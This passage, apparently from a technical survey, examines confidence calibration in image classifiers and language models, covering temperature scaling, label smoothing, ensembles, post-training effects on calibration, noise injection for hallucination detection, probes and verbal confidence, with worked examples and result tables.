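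Suppose a ten-class network has a confidence of 0.90 on each of 1,000 familiar held-out images and gets 900 right. Now suppose we add 100 textures on which it is equally confident, each labeled 0.1 for the top class. The average label on the top class falls to 910/1,100, or 0.83. If the network spreads its remaining probability evenly, a temperature of about 1.17 lowers its confidence to match. It also lowers a confidence of 0.85 to 0.76. In the example at the start of the section, this temperature would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy on the new images from 0.15 to 0.06 and create a gap of 0.07 on the familiar ones, close to the effect of subtracting 0.10.

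Although a single temperature applies to every image, it doesn't lower all confidences by quite the same amount. Here it lowers 0.99 only to 0.97 but reduces middling confidences more, and shifted images more often have middling confidence. Energy-based calibration, which sets a separate temperature for each image, did no better than the single temperature once both methods had been given the textures. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to an image's distance from known examples, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from lowering confidence in general, and little from recognising unfamiliar images.

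The number of textures determines how far confidence falls. The best number varied between tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues chose about 10% of the size of the held-out set after comparing results on familiar and shifted data, so the reported gains may be slightly optimistic for a new task.

### Pretrained models and ensembles

Pretraining is more likely to bring a real improvement. In the same study, networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on shifted data than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. Size did not appear to be the cause, since the difference remained when one transformer design was compared with and without pretraining. The Brier score improved most clearly, partly because the pretrained networks were more accurate. Without correction, the combined loss still gave the best ECE and Brier results in six of the eight tasks,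 though again often with worse results on familiar data.

Results on satellite images are much less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on top. Some encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and others from everyday photographs. On clean images from four classification datasets, both groups had an accuracy of about 84% and an average ECE of 3 to 4 points.

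The researchers then added artificial cloud. At the third of five levels, average accuracy fell to 34%, and all but one encoder had an ECE above 20 points. At the fifth level, cloud covered the whole scene, accuracy was 15%, and ECE ranged from 32 to 82 points. Confidence barely changed in the worst encoders, even though the cloud hid the evidence for their predictions.

Calibration on clean images also barely predicted which encoders would be best calibrated on cloudy ones. Kendall's tau between the ECE rankings on clean images and at the third level of cloud was 0.07, well below the average of 0.50 that Ferianc and colleagues found for training noise. The exact value is uncertain because there were only 16 encoders, but the correlation also declined as sensor noise and motion blur grew stronger.

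Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders became more overconfident than the others because pretraining may have taught them to ignore disturbances, so their features hardly change when cloud appears. The similarity between their features for clean and corrupted images averaged about 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry, compared with 0.61 for the encoders trained on photographs. When the features barely change, the classifier's logits, and therefore its confidence, also stay roughly the same, even though the information needed for the answer has gone. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is correct, training with distorted examples could also cause overconfidence, because it deliberately rewards features that don't change.

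The conflict with the results of Roschewitz and colleagues may come from the training method, since they fine-tuned whole networks, or from the severity of the corruption. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not stop the decline on satellite images. The ensembles were unlikely to stop it because their five members shared one fixed encoder and differed only in the final classifier. Replacing that classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, so this improvement also seems to come largely from lower confidence.

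Ensembles of complete networks did better. When Roschewitz and colleagues combined three models, calibrating each model before averaging gave the best results under shift, while calibrating the average gave better results on familiar data in several tasks. Averaging models that are already calibrated probably leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar data, which offsets the overconfidence caused by the shift. Calibrating the members with unrelated textures often made ensembles worse on shifted data, perhaps because the textures and the averaging together lowered confidence too much.

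### Sketches among the most confident answers

All of these results describe how well confidence matches accuracy within one test set. Xia and colleagues instead tested which images a network is most confident about when familiar and unfamiliar ones are mixed. They pooled 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same thousand classes from ImageNet-Sketch, then selected the 10% of the pool (9,088 images) on which each network was most confident. The networks differed only in the strength of label smoothing. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, and its last column gives the error rate on sketches for ViT-S-16, a small image transformer.

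| Smoothing | Sketches accepted | Errors on them | Error rate, sketches | Error rate, photographs | Error rate, all accepted | Error rate, sketches, ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,148 | 74 | 6.4% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 17.8% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 24.1% | 3.3% | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 27.4% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Smoothing had improved accuracy on the whole pool, so the extra errors came from the ranking. At a smoothing strength of 0.1, ResNet-50 accepted more sketches, but that explains few of the extra errors. If the error rate on sketches had stayed at 6.4%, about 107 of the 1,666 accepted sketches would have been misclassified, instead of 296. The transformer showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

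Xia and colleagues expected the networks to fit sketches less well than photographs. The test is consistent with their account of smoothing, in which smoothing lowers the top logit most when an answer is likely to be right. Under that account, a correct answer on a photograph loses more confidence than a wrong answer on a sketch, and can end up ranked below it.

### Why both results can hold

In the example at the start of the section, suppose smoothing lowers confidence by 0.15 on every familiar image, to 0.75, but by only 0.05 on every shifted one, to 0.80. The gap between confidence and accuracy on shifted images falls from 0.15 to 0.10, so a test of calibration under shift shows an improvement. But a user who accepts the more confident half of a mixed stream now gets the shifted images instead of the familiar ones, and the error rate rises from 10% to 30%.

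Roschewitz and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because they computed ECE and the Brier score separately for familiar and shifted data. AUROC would also miss it if computed separately, since all the images from one source in the example have the same confidence. The pooled test did not measure calibration. The two studies also used different strengths of smoothing, and smoothing probably damages the ranking less at 0.05 than at 0.1 or above.

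No experiment here measured both properties on the same networks, so the closest comparison combines two studies. In Ferianc and colleagues' tests on sketches of the TinyImageNet classes, label smoothing had the lowest ECE of the methods compared above. In Xia and colleagues' test, however, networks trained with label smoothing made far more errors among the sketches they classified most confidently.

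The Brier score might seem to settle the matter, because it rewards separation as well as calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between the training losses, so the combined loss's better Brier scores probably didn't come from more right answers. But an improvement in calibration can hide a loss of separation. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.95 on half of the shifted images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.75 on the other half, where it is right 60% of the time. Its Brier score, counting only the top answer, is

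$$0.21 - 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.2225$$

where the terms are the baseline, resolution and reliability. A second network gives the same answers with a confidence of 0.70 on every image. It has no resolution and no calibration error, so it scores 0.21, which is better, even though its AUROC has dropped from 0.62 to 0.50.

The Brier results therefore show that any drop in separation was smaller than the gain in calibration on most tasks, but they don't show that the ranking was preserved. On at least one task, the combined loss had the lowest ECE but not the lowest Brier score, so another loss must have done better there on accuracy, separation or the probabilities of the remaining classes.

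### Whether confidence collapses

Under natural shifts, smoothing with an entropy penalty usually left networks' uncorrected confidence closer to their accuracy than ordinary training did. Lehmann and colleagues use the word "collapse" for what happens to calibration under corruption. The word fits satellite images under thick cloud, but not the average calibration of smoothed networks under natural shifts.

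The ranking of answers gets worse when the data shift, even without smoothing. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a network with an ideal one that gives the same answers but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the network's accuracy is a and it accepts a share c of the cases, the ideal network's accuracy on those cases is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. At 70% accuracy, a network with perfect ranking could accept 70% of cases without error.

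Real networks fell further below this ideal as CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted, and also on tissue slides from a different hospital. Part of the shortfall may come from images that have become ambiguous, and no ranking could fix that ambiguity. In tests on CIFAR-100 without a shift, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly changed the shortfall, while ensembles reduced the shortfall by reordering the answers.

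In the sketch test, smoothing made the confidence ranking much worse, but the ranking was still useful. At a smoothing strength of 0.1, ResNet-50's most confident tenth of the pool included 19% of the photographs and 3% of the unfamiliar sketches, compared with 20% and 2% without smoothing. "Collapse" fits better when a user sets a strict limit on errors. With a limit of 2%, the ordinary network could answer its most confident tenth of the pool, but the smoothed network could not, because its error rate on its own most confident tenth was 5.2%.

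## Smoothed labels and noise in language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. At each step, it assigns every token a softmax probability and adds one token to the text. Engineers can therefore smooth its labels or inject noise much as they would with an image network. Its probabilities are harder to interpret, however, because they are for the next token, while a user wants to know whether a claim is true.

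### Confidence in an answer letter

Multiple-choice questions nearly avoid this difficulty. The prompt labels the options A to D and asks for a letter, so the answer is a single token. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) let each model write its reply, searched the reply for the first answer letter, and used the probability the model gave that token as its confidence.

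Other researchers count only the probabilities of the listed options. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.15, C 0.03, D 0.02, and all other tokens together 0.20. Its confidence in A is 0.60 by the first method and 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, by the second. ECE figures from papers that use different methods are not directly comparable.

### Confidence in a claim

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital of France is Paris" 15%, and "Rome" 5%. No reply has a probability above 50%, but the first three make the same claim and have a combined probability of 95%.

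Averaging over tokens can cause the opposite error. Many papers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long replies don't automatically get low scores. If a 15-token sentence contains a one-token name with probability 0.5 and every other token has probability 1, that mean is $0.5^{1/15}$, or about 0.95.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid both problems by sampling 50 replies to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, usually with the help of another language model. They take the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the replies as the model's confidence.

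They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, which have only been pretrained on general text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference.

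Calibration over meanings is surprising, because the pretraining loss scores tokens, not meanings. The paper explains it with a model that is 70% confident in its most likely meaning on some questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its loss on those questions by lowering the probability of every reply with that meaning. The paper proves that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss, and then assumes that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. Since the adjustment has to begin with the first token, the model must be able to predict how its replies will divide among meanings before it writes anything.

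To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict that division from the question alone. Among Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, those whose add-ons predicted it well also tended to be well calibrated. When base models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, their final answers were harder to predict in advance and the models were no longer well calibrated. They became underconfident because different chains of reasoning often reached different answers, even though the most common answer was almost always right.

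Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why base language models avoid the overconfidence of many image classifiers. Engineers usually stop pretraining a language model before its loss on new text starts to rise, but they often keep training an image classifier after its loss on new images starts to rise, because its accuracy is still improving. Parts of this explanation remain unproved, and it applies only to questions that resemble the training text.

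### Instruction and preference training

Companies train base models further before releasing them as chat models. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to example requests and good replies. Preference training raises the probability of replies chosen by people or by a program used in their place. Its forms include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

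Minimising cross-entropy and maximising reward lead to different probabilities. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If each right answer earns one point, a model that samples in those proportions earns 0.52 points on average, and a model that always gives the first answer earns 0.60. Maximising reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1.

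*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found early evidence of this effect in an RLHF model that looked badly miscalibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks, though the paper warned that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which charts GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this further training. The base model was well calibrated, and the later version was clearly worse.

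Plaut and colleagues then tested 14 chat models on five datasets. Most were overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models. AUROC, which measures this separation, ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. In a test that deducted points for wrong answers, the models scored substantially better when they abstained below a confidence threshold, and 20 labelled questions were enough to set it. Like forecaster C, the stronger chat models had confidence that was informative but on the wrong scale.

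Later papers also found large calibration errors. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an ECE of 21.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 25.2 for a Llama-3.1-8B trained with instruction tuning and DPO. Using a base model's confidence as a guide cut these errors to 7.0 and 5.4. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the version that had also been trained with DPO. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the phrasing of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model.

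### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to the base and chat versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors as the base versions with a confidence of at least 0.95. The counts also give coverage and selective risk at that threshold.

| Model | Base, coverage | Base, risk | Chat, coverage | Chat, risk | Base, ECE | Chat, ECE |
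|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3.9% | 25% | 24.8% | 9.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2.6% | 31% | 25.6% | 4.2 | 40.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 2.6% | 25% | 10.7% | 1.8 | 26.2 |

A user who kept the same threshold after switching to the chat version would accept far more answers, and a much larger share of them would be wrong. That alone does not show that the ranking got worse, because coverage changed too.

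The paper also reports a loss of separation in chat models. Semantic entropy, which is low when repeated replies agree in meaning and high when they differ, had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, almost chance, in chat models. Other researchers have found much better separation in chat models. In tests described below, a similar measure had an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia questions for the chat version of Mistral-7B. *The Alignment Paradox* describes its repeated sampling only for the confident errors, so its figure may mostly reflect unusually hard cases.

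There are three other reasons to treat the study's results with caution. The chat versions were 8 to 11 points less accurate than the base versions, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE. Confidence was the geometric mean over tokens, so a chat model that put its answers in longer sentences would look more certain for that reason alone. The paper attributes most of the extra confident errors to changed weights rather than the chat format of the prompts, but its own counts suggest otherwise. When the chat models received the same plain prompts as the base models, the extra confident errors fell by about half for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. The chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the change in weights does matter.

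The paper's explanation resembles the account of one-hot training in the opening section. DPO minimises

$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where Δ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and β is a constant. This loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, even on facts the model never learned. The proposed remedy caps βΔ, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain. In a run of ten passes through the data, the cap reduced confident errors by 35% after the eighth pass. After one pass, it reduced them by only 2%.

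*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Qwen3 chat models of several sizes had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions on all three confidence measures it compared. Since *The Alignment Paradox* tested the same model family, the conflict probably comes from differences in the questions, the prompts and the ways of measuring confidence. Post-training often harms calibration, but how much depends heavily on how one measures it.

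### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested whether smoothing can prevent instruction tuning from damaging calibration. An earlier result gave some reason to expect that it could. Desai and Durrett had found that smoothing harmed BERT's calibration on familiar data but improved it on data from other sources, and exam questions differ from most instruction-tuning text.

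Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with a smoothing strength of 0 or 0.1. Both versions also used dropout at a rate of 0.1, so the comparison shows the effect of adding smoothing to dropout. The table gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points.

| Instruction set | Model | Accuracy, unsmoothed | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, unsmoothed | ECE, smoothed |
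|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9 | 59.0 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 63.8 | 63.6 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 52.8 | 53.2 | 34.3 | 12.5 |
| Tulu3 | Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 60.3 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| Tulu3 | LLaMA3-8B | 65.1 | 64.6 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Tulu3 | Gemma2-2B | 53.3 | 53.1 | 34.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2 | 60.2 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 65.4 | 64.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
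| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 54.1 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 1.6 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every row and changed accuracy by about one point at most. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ECE fell from a range of 5.8–13.1 points to 2.9–7.1. The gains were more consistent than on image networks, probably because all nine tuned models started out overconfident.

The paper's explanation of why instruction tuning harms calibration is less well supported. The paper cites a theorem that links calibration on new data to the independence of a network's internal features, and earlier findings that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. It then argues that smoothing keeps them diverse. Müller and colleagues observed nearly the opposite in image networks, where smoothing pulled the examples of each class into tight clusters.

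### The entropy bound

Smoothing helped smaller LLaMA3 models less. The improvement shrank from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion, and again at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how concentrated a model's predictions can be.

The last layer multiplies a hidden vector of D numbers by a matrix to get one logit for each of the V tokens. If ρ is the norm of that matrix times the largest possible size of a hidden number, the whole vector of logits has a length of at most ρ√D. Within that limit, the most concentrated prediction has one high logit and V − 1 equal low ones. Writing

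$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\rho\sqrt{\frac{DV}{V-1}}\right)$$

for the ratio of a low token's probability to the top token's, they show that the entropy H of any prediction satisfies

$$H \ge \log\bigl(1+(V-1)\gamma\bigr) + \frac{\rho\gamma\sqrt{DV(V-1)}}{1+(V-1)\gamma}$$

When γ is small, the minimum grows roughly in proportion to V and shrinks exponentially with √D. The top token's probability can be at most 1/(1 + (V − 1)γ). If ρ = 0.3, D = 2,048 and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, for example, this limit is about 0.75. Doubling D raises it to 0.999, while cutting the vocabulary to 32,000 tokens with D still at 2,048 raises it to 0.96. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore could not easily become overconfident, so smoothing would have little to correct.

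Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this pattern. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, a step in Gemma 2 models that squashes the logits into a fixed range. They argue that it lowers the entropy bound, which lets a small model become overconfident. But a cap makes large logits smaller, which by itself should raise the minimum entropy. The bound also depends on ρ, which differs between models. It is safer to conclude that smoothing helps when a model is overconfident, and that size and vocabulary alone do not determine overconfidence.

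### Results in other languages

A follow-up by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested similar models on two multilingual benchmarks of exam questions. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten. The table gives average ECE on GlobalMMLU in percentage points.

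| Model | Base | OpenHermes, unsmoothed | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu3, unsmoothed | Tulu3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

Tuning raised confidence even in languages missing from the instruction data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Smoothing the labels of the instruction data reduced this overconfidence, even though the data contained no Yoruba.

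The gains were smaller on MMLU-ProX. Smoothing lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's ECE from 15.9 to 15.3 points after OpenHermes tuning and from 16.3 to 14.8 after Tulu3. The base Mistral-7B, with an ECE of 15.0 points, was worse calibrated than either of its tuned versions, so instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration.

The low ECE on GlobalMMLU may reflect little more than low confidence on every question, as with the smoothed image network on sketches. After tuning, the models answered only 36% to 44% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The smoothed Gemma2-2B's predictions had an average entropy of about 1.7, apparently in bits, compared with 2 for an even split among four options.

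The study measured confidence by comparing only the listed options, which casts doubt on both standard explanations of the improvement. With a strength of 0.1 and a huge vocabulary, smoothing would shrink a perfect learner's probability for each answer letter by almost exactly a tenth, but comparing the letters with one another cancels that change. Vocabulary size also hardly limits how confident a model can be when choosing among four letters. The benefit must therefore come from the way smoothing restrains the logits of real, imperfect models during tuning.

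### Multiple choice without a ranking

The 2025 paper reports accuracy and two measures of calibration error. Its main results and appendix don't include AUROC, selective risk or any test on free-form answers. The main results of the multilingual study also don't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The 2025 paper's main table doesn't compare smoothing with temperature scaling, although a single temperature had largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration in 2022. Nobody appears to have published the missing measurements since.

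The gap matters because Xia and colleagues found that smoothing in image networks lowered the top logit most on answers that were likely to be right. Their formula applies to any softmax output, including one over tokens. Instruction tuning also leaves many next tokens uncertain, so this uneven effect shouldn't fade as it does when a network fits its training set perfectly. But most of those tokens are ordinary words, so it is unclear how much of the effect would carry over to the answer letters in exam questions.

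Smoothing could also add random tokens to free-form answers. A perfect learner trained with a smoothing strength of 0.1 would assign a tenth of its probability at every step to a random token. In a sampled reply of 20 tokens, the chance of at least one such token would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Real models don't match this target exactly, and lowering the sampling temperature suppresses unlikely tokens. Still, confidence measured by comparing sampled replies could behave very differently from confidence measured by the probability of an answer letter.

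### Noise at prediction time

Repeated sampling has a weakness of its own. In *The Alignment Paradox*, 68% of the chat models' confident errors came back as the same wrong answer when the researchers sampled again. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, try to expose unstable answers by disturbing the model itself:

1. Draw a random vector whose entries lie between 0 and a small limit, such as 0.07.
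2. Add it to the activations of the feed-forward blocks in roughly the top third of the layers, using the same vector in every chosen layer and for every token of the reply.
3. Sample a reply at a temperature of 0.5, and repeat the whole procedure with new noise until there are ten replies.
4. Take the most common answer as the prediction, and compute the entropy of the ten answers.

The entropy of ten answers is zero if they all agree, and 0.61 in natural units if seven agree and the other three share a different answer. High entropy marks the prediction as doubtful. Adding a constant noise vector to a layer's activations has nearly the same effect as changing its bias weights, so each reply comes from a slightly different model. Reusing one vector across layers matters because independent noise partly cancels out. With Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic word problems, AUROC was 0.765 without noise,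 0.802 with independent noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

The table shows AUROC without and with noise for six chat models on arithmetic (GSM8K), commonsense questions (CSQA) and trivia (TriviaQA).

| Model | GSM8K, without | GSM8K, with | CSQA, without | CSQA, with | TriviaQA, without | TriviaQA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.590 | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
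| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.751 | 0.766 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 | 0.785 | 0.765 | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.734 | 0.751 |

The average gain was about 0.05 on arithmetic, 0.02 on commonsense and 0.01 on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more when a model reasons through several steps, because the disturbance builds up from one step to the next. Llama-2-7B's arithmetic accuracy hardly changed, from 23.6% without noise to 24.1% with it. In a test that discarded Llama-3.2-3B's most uncertain answers, the remaining answers were more accurate with noise than without it.

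Extra randomness alone does not seem to explain the gain. A higher sampling temperature also makes replies more varied, but raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise brought no further improvement on arithmetic, whereas adding noise at 0.8 did. The kind of disturbance also matters. Randomly dropping 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward blocks cut accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%, while added noise left it at 70.8%. The model had not been trained with either disturbance, and Liu and colleagues suspect that dropping a unit destroys information that adding a little noise preserves.

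The amount of noise needs tuning. The table uses the setting that did best on validation questions for each model and dataset. With one setting for all three datasets, scaled to the size of the activations, Llama-3.2-3B kept a little over half of its gain on arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues interpret the noise as a sample from a Bayesian distribution over plausible models, which would make the added spread a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The objection to a fixed dropout rate also applies here, because an engineer, not the amount of training data, sets the width of the noise. The AUROC results don't depend on the Bayesian interpretation and support the more modest claim that wrong answers tend to change more than right ones when the model is slightly disturbed.

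Adding noise during training adjusts a language model's weights so that it produces the right text despite the noise, much as input noise favours a flatter function. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, adds Gaussian noise to a model's hidden states during fine-tuning, scaled to their spread and to the model's uncertainty. Noise added at prediction time leaves the weights unchanged and is used to measure how easily the answer changes. Training with noise could make this measurement less useful, since a model trained to resist noise might also keep giving the same wrong answers when noise is added to detect them.

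## Does a language model's stated confidence follow what it knows?

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting how people write about their confidence, not for describing its own probabilities. When a chat model writes "I am 95% sure", the number may still match those probabilities, but we can only find out by measuring.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term faithful calibration for this agreement. For a reply with L statements, the score is

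$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)\bigr|$$

where dec is how decisive a statement sounds to a reader and conf is the model's internal confidence in it, both between 0 and 1. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the baseline for unrelated values is 0.5.

Faithfulness is different from calibration. A model with an internal confidence of 0.90 that writes "90%" is faithful even if it is right only 60% of the time. A model that writes "80%" after every answer can be calibrated, like forecaster A in the opening section, without being faithful.

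### Four readings of confidence

The answer probability comes from the model's token probabilities, as in the previous section. A variant called P(True) prompts the model with a proposed answer and the question of whether it is correct, then takes the probability of the token "True". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the 2022 paper in which they repaired an RLHF model's calibration by adjusting a single temperature.

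Agreement is the share of repeated replies that give the same answer. It takes several runs but no access to the model's internals.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations. An engineer collects answers already marked right or wrong, records the vector h of activations at one layer and token for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

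predicts the marks. The language model itself does not change.

Verbal confidence is the number or phrase that the model writes when asked. It works through any chat interface and needs only one reply.

These readings can disagree about a single question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three readings scored a wrong answer and a right one.

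| Reading | "BMW" (wrong) | "Volvo Buses" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.76 | about 0 |
| P(True) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Probe | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The answer probability is also the expected agreement, since about 76 of every 100 replies sampled at a temperature of 1 would be "BMW". "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. P(True) was high for both answers, and only the probe clearly favoured the right one.

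Gekhman and colleagues left out verbal confidence because it had worked poorly in early tests. The model's verbal confidence would probably have been high too, since its stated confidence never fell below 50% in a separate test of more than 500 trivia questions, described below.

### What a probe can show

The Volvo question comes from a study in which Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer scored higher. The Volvo question had two right and four wrong candidate answers, making eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs by answer probability, in five by P(True), and in all eight by the probe.

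The probe did better than every score based on token probabilities for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best such score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1% and none of 1,000 sampled answers was right.

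This hidden information was only partly usable. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever sampling had missed it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

Comparing a probe with a stated number is not quite fair, because only the probe was trained with an answer key. A probe can also separate right answers from wrong ones without detecting any doubt about a particular answer. If a model usually gets record labels wrong, for example, the probe can do this by recognising questions about record labels. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

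Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Gemma 3 27B. They could decode whether an answer was correct from many positions in the text, including some where changing the activations had no effect on the stated confidence.

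### Near-maximum confidence in small models

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, although most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separated correct answers from incorrect ones, ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Most of that separation came from the few ratings below the ceiling.

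Token probabilities explained almost none of the variation in stated confidence. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because stated confidence hardly varied. Averaged over the models, it still had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty.

Cacioli attributes the saturation to the combination of small models and a minimal prompt. Replacing the numbers with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help and disrupted the answers themselves. Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

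*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compares several measures of confidence on the same questions. The paper is mainly about using training to remove the gap, but it first tests an unmodified Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions.

| Reading | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |

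The model got 57.2% of the questions right and stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers. A user who rejected everything below that level would discard only about 23 answers. Even if all 23 were wrong, about 405 of the 428 errors would remain. The paper also lists an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but the score behind it is how many of the samples were correct, not how much they agreed. A user would need the answer key to compute that score.

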